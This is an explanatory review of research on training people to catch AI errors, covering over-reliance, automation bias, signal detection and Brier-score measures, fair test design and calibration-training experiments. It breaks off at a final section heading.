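# Training people to detect AI errors: what works, what carries over and what lasts

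## Why people miss AI errors

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers. They answer almost any question, but some of the answers are wrong, so readers have to decide what to do with each one. Training in error detection aims to help people catch more of the wrong answers and still use the right ones, through instruction or practice.

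Psychologists were already studying this problem in the 1990s, among pilots who worked with automated cockpit aids. Some of the terms used today come from that research, but many of the training methods come from work on overconfidence, biased reasoning and forecasting.

### What counts as an error

Here, an AI error is an output that is wrong by a standard the user could in principle apply, even if they lack the time or knowledge to do so at that moment. For example, they might check an output by watching a film, redoing a sum or reading a label. The definition excludes matters of taste and questions that nobody can yet settle.

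The simplest AI error is a false fact. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked the language model Step 3.5 Flash what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. It answered that she drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. A faulty inference starts from correct facts and draws the wrong conclusion. Told that five machines make five widgets in five minutes, an assistant might conclude that 100 machines need 100 minutes to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time regardless of how many machines are running. An unsafe suggestion is wrong because following it can cause harm. For example, a cleaning tip might recommend adding vinegar to bleach, which releases chlorine gas.

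### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They distinguish this from trust, which is an attitude, and from merely agreeing with the system. If an assistant answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a user who accepts every answer scores 90%. That may well be better than the user could do alone, but the user has caught none of the ten errors.

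One explanation of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence because a machine produced it. People also accept wrong answers because they are in a hurry or have no way to tell that the answers are wrong. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine.

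Under-reliance gets less attention, but it is easy to find. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers with different profiles and used it less than they could have. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that some participants fact-checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Training everyone to behave this way would replace over-reliance with under-reliance, so an evaluation has to count the right answers people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

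### How people do without training

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles like the widget problem above, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale, on others. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

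Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot's correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they did distinguish between the two, but only a little. Their confidence averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and was not significantly lower among those who by chance received more wrong answers. The study's design may have made the errors unusually hard to catch, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tended to reach by intuition and so often confirmed a first impression.

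Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so that the model would almost always give a wrong answer. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the conditions with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. One experiment also measured confidence under those conditions, and the average on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

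In three of the experiments, some participants were paid for accuracy. They gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants consulted the model less when they had the choice, and they answered more accurately, but they declined to answer only slightly more often. In the last experiment, where wrong advice appeared automatically beside each question, paid participants declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right and got 79% wrong. Paid participants without AI declined 39% and got 34% wrong. At those rates, a participant with AI would lose about 39 cents over six questions, and one without it about 4 cents.

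AI access and payment had more or less independent effects on how often people declined to answer, although the researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment. They conclude that AI access changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train that ability. However, the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, and it remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when advice is usually right.

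Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied naturally occurring errors. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, ranging from factual look-ups to whether an AI agent's message was deceptive. They treated the most common answer among three raters as a "committee" verdict. In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a rationale but without the model's confidence.

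Overall accuracy was almost the same without this assistance (62.5%) as with it (61.7%). However, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right. Sonnet answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, so the modest gain on those almost cancelled the large loss on the rest, and an organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed both changes.

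The raters were often shown the right answer but didn't choose it. On a set of questions about deception, where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the responses that picked from the list picked the right one. In a second form of assistance, the model Gemini 3 Flash split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident of. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's own errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a similar drop. The study also included plans for a household robot. Unassisted committees judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

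The paper describes these comparisons as observational. Each condition came from a separate study, and the records do not establish that raters were assigned to conditions at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the gap. "Wrong" also refers to the answer the model gave on its own, which was not always the advice a rater saw. In addition, 800 of the questions asked which of two replies another person had preferred, with earlier parts of the conversation missing, and a wrong answer to such a question is hardly an error in the sense defined above. Still, the result points in the same direction as the randomised experiments on puzzles and films.

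### Three causes of a missed error

A person may miss an AI error because they did not check the output, lacked the knowledge to check it, or checked it and were persuaded it was correct. The missed error looks the same in a table of results in all three cases.

The clearest evidence on people's failure to check AI answers comes from Yazan and colleagues, who observed behaviour directly. Their 199 participants answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. They were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Over-reliance on the chatbot persisted. Some participants always checked and others never did, depending mainly on existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Even frequent checking of this kind is poorly targeted. People report being more selective, however. In *When Should I Trust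 This?*, a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), most said they verify answers at least some of the time, and the researchers describe the checking as selective.

People may also check an answer less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude and found that when the output was a finished product, such as a document or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. This is weak evidence that they checked less overall, since they may have run the code or asked a colleague outside the chat.

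People miss many AI errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them. Without any AI, people got barely a quarter of the film questions right, and rereading the chatbot's answer could not have supplied a fact they didn't know, such as the colour of a turtle. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted committees were wrong on 63.3% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 79.4% for assisted committees, so most of the failures were present without assistance. People who notice a gap in their knowledge can still avoid missing an error by consulting another source or saying "I don't know". The film experiments suggest that a ready answer makes people less likely to notice the gap, or less willing to act on it.

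Persuasion is the hardest cause to see from outside, because it can look like diligence. One question in the same study asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fell a set number of years after those of two other Danes. The correct answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. One rater began from a name and birth year that Gemini had filled in, worked through two rounds of smaller questions, lost the correct name in the second round and settled on Thomas Vinterberg. The rater did a lot of work but followed the model's lead throughout. Technion's *Who says that's true?*, a summary of research at the Israeli university, describes a milder version in which many users checked whether a bot had represented its chosen sources accurately but did not compare sources for themselves. Tone can also persuade. Yazan and colleagues found that participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot's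 style was warm than when it was neutral.

Researchers cannot tell these causes apart from final answers alone. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, so the number who failed to check is unknown. A training study can do better by asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, to find out what they knew, and then logging what they open, to find out whether they checked.

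### What training could change

Failure to check is the most promising target for training because it depends partly on motivation. An incentive of a few cents per question led people to consult the model less and override it more. But Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. No one will verify all of those, so the useful skill is choosing which ones to check.

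Training could plausibly reduce persuasion too. In the experiment by Shaw and Nave, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed them less. A short course is unlikely to raise intelligence, but it might change how much people trust a chatbot, or get them into the habit of working out an answer before reading the chatbot's. Knowing more about chatbots may also help. In the browsing study, participants who knew more about them were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though these participants may have differed in other ways. Marcoccia and colleagues list the effect of teaching people how language models fail as an open question.

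People also miss errors when they lack subject knowledge, and an afternoon of training won't give a layperson a pharmacist's understanding of drug interactions. But training can teach people to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge and where to turn next. When the gap in knowledge is wide and checking takes a lot of time or effort, changing the AI system, for example by letting it decline to answer, may help more than any training for its users.

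A higher score at the end of a training session is weak evidence that someone has learned a skill. The improvement should also show transfer and retention. Transfer is improvement on tasks, subjects, kinds of error or models that the training did not include. Retention is improvement that remains on a test given after a delay. Someone who practises on film questions with Step 3.5 Flash may learn only that this model is bad at films. In July 2026, three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered the same questions correctly, though all three got the question about Monica's car wrong. Someone who distrusted their film answers just as much would have caught that error but also rejected many correct answers.

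## How to measure whether training improved detection

A person who catches more AI errors after a course may have become better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or may have become more suspicious of all answers. The number of caught errors rises in both cases. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the two changes separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this separation the theory's major contribution to psychology. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and jury decisions.

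### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every AI answer leaves the reader with some doubt. Wrong answers tend to raise more doubt than right ones, but some wrong answers look sound and some right ones look odd. On a graph, the levels of doubt form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for wrong answers further to the right. The reader flags every answer that raises more than a certain level of doubt, called the criterion.

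The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the reader flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that the reader flags. A reader who lowers the criterion becomes more suspicious of every answer, so both rates go up. To raise H without raising F, the reader has to get better at discrimination, which reduces the overlap between the curves.

The usual measure of discrimination is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

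d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel the function is NORMSINV. A d' of zero means the reader cannot tell wrong answers from right ones, and higher values mean the reader is better at telling them apart.

A second formula gives the position of the criterion:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

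When c is zero, the criterion lies midway between the two peaks. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag answers, and a negative c means the reader flags them readily.

The right remedy depends on whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. Factory quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion changes. Teaching them what a fault looks like would not address that change.

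Studies define a hit differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. If rejecting incorrect advice is the hit instead, the same decisions give the same d' but the opposite sign of c. A "conservative" shift can therefore mean more suspicion in one study and less in another.

### Two courses that catch the same number of errors

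Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The table shows how one person handles them before training, and how the same person might handle them after either of two courses.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 200 wrong answers) | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| False alarms (of 800 right answers) | 80 | 176 | 80 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
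| False alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| d' | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 74.4% | 84.0% |

Before training, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. The 80 hits and the 720 right answers left unflagged add up to 800 correct judgments out of 1,000, an accuracy of 80%, which is the same as for someone who flagged nothing.

After either course, the person catches 50% more errors, but only course B improved discrimination. Course A lowered the criterion without changing d', so the 40 extra hits came with 96 extra false alarms. A formula in Stanislaw and Todorov's guide converts d' into the probability that the person would pick out the wrong answer if shown one wrong and one right answer side by side. That probability is about 77% before training or after course A, and about 86% after course B.

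After course B, c also falls, although the person flags no more right answers than before. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the curves move apart. A fall in c is therefore weak evidence of blanket suspicion unless the false alarm rate has also risen.

Course A might still be worthwhile, even though it makes people more suspicious without making them better at telling which answers are wrong. If a missed error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily could with drug doses, the extra suspicion prevents more harm than it causes.

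People's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before deciding, can also change while accuracy stays similar. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI systems that recommend an answer with systems organised around hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but the recommendations led people to decide on less evidence.

d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no verdicts, but they can from confidence ratings. They treat each rating level as a separate criterion and plot the resulting hit rates against the false alarm rates, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

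Short tests can also produce a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, as when someone flags all ten wrong answers. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of wrong answers and to the number of right answers. This changes 10 out of 10 to 10.5 out of 11, or about 0.95.

### A real course scored with d'

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, used these measures to evaluate a 30-minute lesson in spotting AI-generated images. This task differs from catching wrong answers, but training for either can simply make people more suspicious. In an earlier study they cite, training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

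The 32 participants, intelligence analysts working for the US government, judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones after it. Half of the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order. After the lesson, d' was 0.36 higher and c was 0.12 lower, but the change in c was not statistically significant. The lesson's effect was therefore more like course B's than course A's.

The paper's headline figures, a rise in accuracy of 9 points overall and 14.2 points on real images, are less reliable because they measure how much more one group improved than the other. If the lesson had helped both groups equally and the two image sets had been equally hard, both figures would have been zero, however good the lesson was. The paper concludes that the gain came mainly from real images, but averaging the two groups' gains from its regression estimates gives an improvement of about 5.5 points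 overall, 8 on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones. The d' analysis, which did average over the groups, agrees with these smaller figures.

### Confidence and the Brier score

A test can ask people for the probability that each answer is wrong, which records how sure they are in a way that a yes-or-no flag doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between these probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lower scores are better. If someone says there is a 90% chance that an answer is wrong, the score for that answer is 0.01 if it is wrong and 0.81 if it is right.

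Two people can reach the same Brier score for different reasons, so researchers split it into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variability + calibration error − discrimination

To calculate calibration error and discrimination, the researcher groups the answers by the stated probability that they are wrong. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual share of wrong answers. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of wrong answers and the overall share. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Outcome variability, which the person being tested cannot control, is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of wrong answers.

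*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) uses an example from Liberman and Tversky. A doctor predicts the sex of each newborn by always giving a 50% chance of a boy. About half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which babies will be boys. The calibration and discrimination parts of the Brier score are both zero, so the score equals the outcome variability, 0.25.

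A second doctor says 100% for half of the births and 0% for the other half, and is right 80% of the time in both groups. This doctor is badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.04. But discrimination is 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0.20, which is better than the first doctor's. If the second doctor learned to say 80% and 20% instead, the calibration error would disappear and the score would improve to 0.16, even though the doctor had learned nothing new about the births.

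Like the first doctor, an AI user who put the chance of error at 20% for each of the 1,000 answers above would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which were wrong. An evaluation of training has to measure both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, especially since the feedback that improved one in Stone and Opel's experiment did not improve the other.

The score is easy to misread when the test changes. The person who always says 20% scores 0.16 on those answers, while someone equally ignorant who always says 50% on a test with half the answers wrong scores 0.25, a difference due entirely to outcome variability. Stone and Opel note that people who start using more distinct probability levels get a higher discrimination score even if they have learned nothing, so the response scale should stay the same from the first test to the last.

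### What a fair test needs

Good formulas cannot make up for a badly designed test. The table lists six features of a fair test and the mistake each helps prevent.

| A fair test has | Without it, a researcher may wrongly conclude that |
|---|---|
| Correct AI answers among the test items | people learned to spot errors, when they learned to doubt everything |
| A realistic share of wrong answers | the course will raise accuracy at work, when it will lower it |
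| An untrained control group | the course caused a gain that came from taking the test twice |
| Unseen items, with the two test sets swapped for half the participants | people gained a skill, when they remembered the items or got an easier second test |
| A delayed test without reminders | the skill lasts, when people were following fresh instructions |
| Records of behaviour as well as self-report | people use AI differently, when only their opinion of it has changed |

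If the test contained only wrong answers, courses A and B would look identical, since both raise the hit rate from 40% to 60%. This is why the film questions described earlier would be a poor test of training.

A test in which half the answers are wrong is convenient, but it overstates the benefit of suspicion. If 500 of the 1,000 answers in the example were wrong, the same hit and false alarm rates would give an accuracy of 65% before course A and 69% after it. The course would look like a success, although it lowers accuracy whenever fewer than 37.5% of answers are wrong. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham make the same point about fake news in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*. Most people see more true news than false, so a lesson that makes them doubt all of it would probably do harm overall.

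A realistic test has to be long, however. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, 200 answers contain only ten errors. A designer could include more errors and recalculate accuracy for the real error rate, but that assumes people search just as well when errors are rare.

Research on the game Bad News shows what can go wrong without a control group or swapped items. Players act as someone spreading misinformation and learn six common techniques, which is meant to help them recognise those techniques later. Of the 14 experiments on the game that Seabrooke and colleagues list, eight had no control group and ten showed people the same headlines before and after playing. In one experiment with a control group, people who had not played also became significantly more suspicious on the second test, though less so than the players.

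One of the 14, with 1,002 participants in India, found a clear gain in discrimination. It used new headlines for the second test, but everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in reverse order, and found no significant change in discrimination or general suspicion. Even those who saw the original order showed no significant gain in discrimination, so the order alone may not explain the earlier result. The two samples also differed, and each test had only two true headlines, which is very few for estimating how people treat true news.

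The dispute continues. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) rescored 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos of this kind improve discrimination. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes the analysis as a reply from the method's proponents, based on their own experiments. Combining experiments reduces random error, but it doesn't make up for a missing control group in any of the original studies.

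The study of intelligence analysts meets some of these requirements. It included real images and swapped the two sets. Five of the test images had also appeared in the lesson, so the researchers repeated their main analysis without them. But half of the images were AI-generated. Everyone also received the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The second test followed straight after the lesson, so it could not show whether the gain lasted. Kamali and colleagues themselves cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, in which an improvement among Americans did not persist.

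Self-reports can change while behaviour stays the same. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a set of experiments mainly testing an instruction to be sceptical, 131 people classified images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was at first about 90% accurate, fell in steps to about 45% and then recovered. Participants reported less trust and more distrust while accuracy was low, but once it recovered they performed as they had before, with a d' of about 2.0. The researchers concluded that the errors had not changed how people used the advice.

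The same experiments measured behaviour in a useful way, by comparing each person's d' with and without advice. Correct advice raised d' by roughly 1.5, and incorrect advice lowered it by roughly 0.7. If people could fully tell good advice from bad, correct advice would still have raised their d', but incorrect advice would not have lowered it.

### How differently studies score the same behaviour

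Even well-designed studies are hard to compare, because researchers score reliance on AI in different ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and identified three approaches. In the traditional view, researchers consider only whether the AI's advice and the person's final answer were correct. In the appropriateness view, they also consider the person's first answer, and count only cases where the person or the AI, but not both, was right at the start. In the dominance view, they judge whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Ten studies use the first view, ten the second and two the third. The table shows how each would classify four cases.

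| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

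In the second case, someone corrects a mistake by following good advice. This counts as a success under two of the views and as a beneficial kind of over-reliance under the third.

The choice of formula can matter even more. Suppose a person receives wrong advice from an AI in 80 cases. In 60 of them, the person had already made the same mistake and sticks to it. In the other 20, the person had the right answer but abandons it in ten. In a further 80 cases, the AI is right and the person's first answer is wrong. The traditional measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. The formula in the review's appendix counts only right answers that the person abandoned and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 10 of 100, or 10%. A third measure, relative self-reliance, is the share of initially right answers that the person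 kept when the advice was wrong, here 10 of 20, or 50%.

All three numbers describe the same behaviour, so a training study should publish the full counts of first answers, AI answers and final answers. Others can then calculate whichever measure they need. The counts would also show the 60 shared mistakes, which relative self-reliance leaves out.

The most common measure in the review is plain accuracy, which 16 studies report. Thirteen report over-reliance, but only eight report under-reliance. The review does not list d' among the measures. Twenty of the studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

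Twenty also had people answer first, see the advice and then decide again. This makes them think about the question before they see the AI's answer, which chatbot users often don't do. A course that works under those conditions should also be tested with the AI's answer shown first.

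## Calibration training and the choice of feedback

Calibration training teaches people to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. It is cheap and quick, and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, so it is an obvious candidate for making AI users harder to mislead. None of the experiments below involved AI, but they show that what people learn depends on the kind of feedback they get, and that the kind most calibration courses use rarely improves discrimination.

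### The standard procedure

A trainee answers a long list of questions and gives a probability with each answer. One question in *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) is whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The trainee picks one and states the chance of being right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

The trainer then groups the answers by stated probability, such as 60% to 69%, and works out the share of right answers in each group. Plotting these shares against the stated probabilities gives a calibration curve. The points lie on the diagonal if the trainee is perfectly calibrated and mostly below it if the trainee is overconfident. The trainee studies the graph, adjusts and answers a new set of questions.

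Most untrained people are overconfident. Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes experiments in which people got only 70% to 85% of answers right when they said they were completely sure. In one experiment, 39 of 42 people were willing to bet money on answers they had rated at odds of 50 to 1 or better. Together they would have lost more than $140.

Plous says that reliably assessing someone's calibration takes hundreds of judgments. With only 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated person who is 80% confident in each answer can easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right (65% to 95%) by luck alone. A course that showed AI users a calibration graph after 20 answers would therefore mostly be showing them the effects of chance.

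A trainer can ask AI users how sure they are of their own verdict, or how likely it is that the AI's answer is wrong. Stone and Opel used the second form because the first can hide discrimination. Suppose a well-calibrated doctor gives some babies a 75% chance of being a boy and others a 25% chance. The doctor can partly tell boys from girls, but is 75% sure of every prediction, so a score based on that confidence would show no discrimination.

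### Fast learning and its limits

In the best-known training experiment, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 judgments each. After every session, they saw their own calibration graph and scores and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

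The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The researchers could not say why, though people may not have recognised that the skill applied.

Such fast learning suggests that people were making a simple adjustment, such as lowering all their numbers. A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), supports this. It retested 15 of the trained participants three to twelve months later, alongside 12 untrained people and eight people who had done or assisted with research on probability judgments. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more inhabitants. The researchers expected a question to be harder when the two populations were closer.

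The trained group was better calibrated than the untrained group. Untrained people said they were 100% certain on 22.4% of the questions and got 85% of those right. Trained people said so on 9.6% of the questions and got 96% of those right.

Training lowered people's confidence overall but did not make it a better guide to which questions were hard. The researchers tested this by dividing the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in accuracy, so a ratio of 1 would be ideal. The ratio was 0.37 for untrained people and 0.30 for trained people, a difference that was not significant. When the trained group's accuracy was 20 points higher on easy questions, its confidence was only about 6 points higher.

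This insensitivity makes the trained group's good calibration harder to interpret. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so everyone has some level of difficulty at which the two errors cancel out. The trained group got 68% of the questions right, close to the 67% in its last round of training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the group may just have been lucky that the test was about as hard as its practice questions. Similarly, an AI user who practises on a batch of answers, half of them wrong, may learn a level of doubt that suits that batch and then apply it to an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

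The eight researchers did better on sensitivity, with a ratio of 0.60, but all were underconfident. They knew that people are usually overconfident and had overcorrected. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on this research programme, calls their adjustment a technical correction. It concludes that people become more sensitive to what they know only by changing how they think, not just the numbers they give.

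### Three kinds of feedback

Researchers distinguish three kinds of feedback. For each kind, the table gives an invented example involving someone using an AI assistant and lists the usual effects in the experiments described below.

| Feedback | Example | Effect on calibration | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "The answer you just accepted was wrong." | Mixed | Usually small |
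| Performance feedback | "You were 90% sure on average, but right 70% of the time." | Usually improves it | Usually none |
| Environmental feedback | "This assistant often gets page numbers wrong." | Can make overconfidence worse | Improves it |

Stone and Opel compared performance and environmental feedback on a single task. They recruited 84 undergraduates who knew little about art and showed them slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures, from four periods: Classical, Medieval, Renaissance and Impressionist. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two named periods. They judged 100 slides before training and 100 new ones afterwards, at five a minute. Half of each set was hard and half easy, based on the results of 50 other students. Everyone heard a short explanation of calibration first, and the three most accurate students won $20 each.

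The training took about 45 minutes. An experimenter showed each of the 29 students in the performance group a calibration graph of their own judgments, discussed it for two to five minutes and advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The 30 students in the environmental group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, received a handout listing five to ten features of each period and took a quiz on 20 slides. Both groups could use their notes in the second test. The other 25 students did an unrelated task.

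The table shows each group's results before and after training. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence. Discrimination is the part of the Brier score explained earlier, and higher is better.

| | Performance feedback | Environmental feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | |
| Overconfidence (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
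| Discrimination | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Correct answers | 56.2% → 58.3% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 58.2% → 60.4% |
| **Easy slides** | | | |
| Overconfidence (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Correct answers | 72.6% → 74.6% | 73.9% → 81.1% | 74.8% → 79.4% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence on both kinds of slide, but the reduction was significantly larger than in the group without feedback only on the hard slides, where the difference was barely significant. Students given this feedback followed the advice to avoid extremes. They mostly stopped using 0% and 100% and gave probabilities between 30% and 70% instead. Their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell Medieval works from Renaissance ones, did not measurably improve.

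The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides far more than no feedback did. On the easy slides the difference was not significant, because the group without feedback unexpectedly improved too. But the lecture made students overconfident. On the easy slides their accuracy rose by 7 points while their average confidence rose by 14, from 78% to 92%.

Stone and Opel suggest that the handout caused this by presenting the features of each period as if they were conclusive. They contrast the handout with an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people learned to tell European from American handwriting by studying samples and working out the rules for themselves. Those people got 71% right, compared with 51% for people who had not studied the samples, and were less overconfident.

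More information can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Plous describes a study by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists and students read a four-part case history and answered the same questions after each part. After the first part, they were 33% confident on average and 26% correct. Their confidence grew with each part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% were overconfident.

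In the art experiment, though, the lecture did more good than harm. On the hard slides, the Brier score improved from 0.287 to 0.233 after the lecture, from 0.293 to 0.259 after performance feedback, and from 0.286 to 0.273 with no feedback. Only the lecture group improved significantly more than the group without feedback. The students took the second test straight after training with their notes in front of them, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they would remember.

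Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found a similar pattern for forecasts of football games. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration worked, and the improvement again came in a single step, this time between the second and third sessions. Another group received feedback on discrimination, or how well their forecasts separated winners from losers, which gave them no new information about who would win the next games. This feedback helped very little, about as much as simply learning the results.

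Outcome feedback has had opposite effects in different experiments. Stone and Opel describe one by Arkes and colleagues in which people tried five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the correct answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the rest were overconfident. In another, by Stankov and Crawford, people who saw the correct answers during a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback affects confidence mainly by telling people how well they are doing. A trainer could therefore make AI users more cautious by starting with a few surprising AI mistakes, but this would change their general level of suspicion, as course A did in the earlier example.

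The kinds of feedback can overlap. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), every kind of feedback tested improved calibration. Performance feedback also improved forecasting skill, as did outcome feedback laid out in the same format as the task, but simple outcome feedback did not. One possible explanation is that results in this format also help people see where their forecasts go wrong, which would make them partly environmental feedback.

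### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

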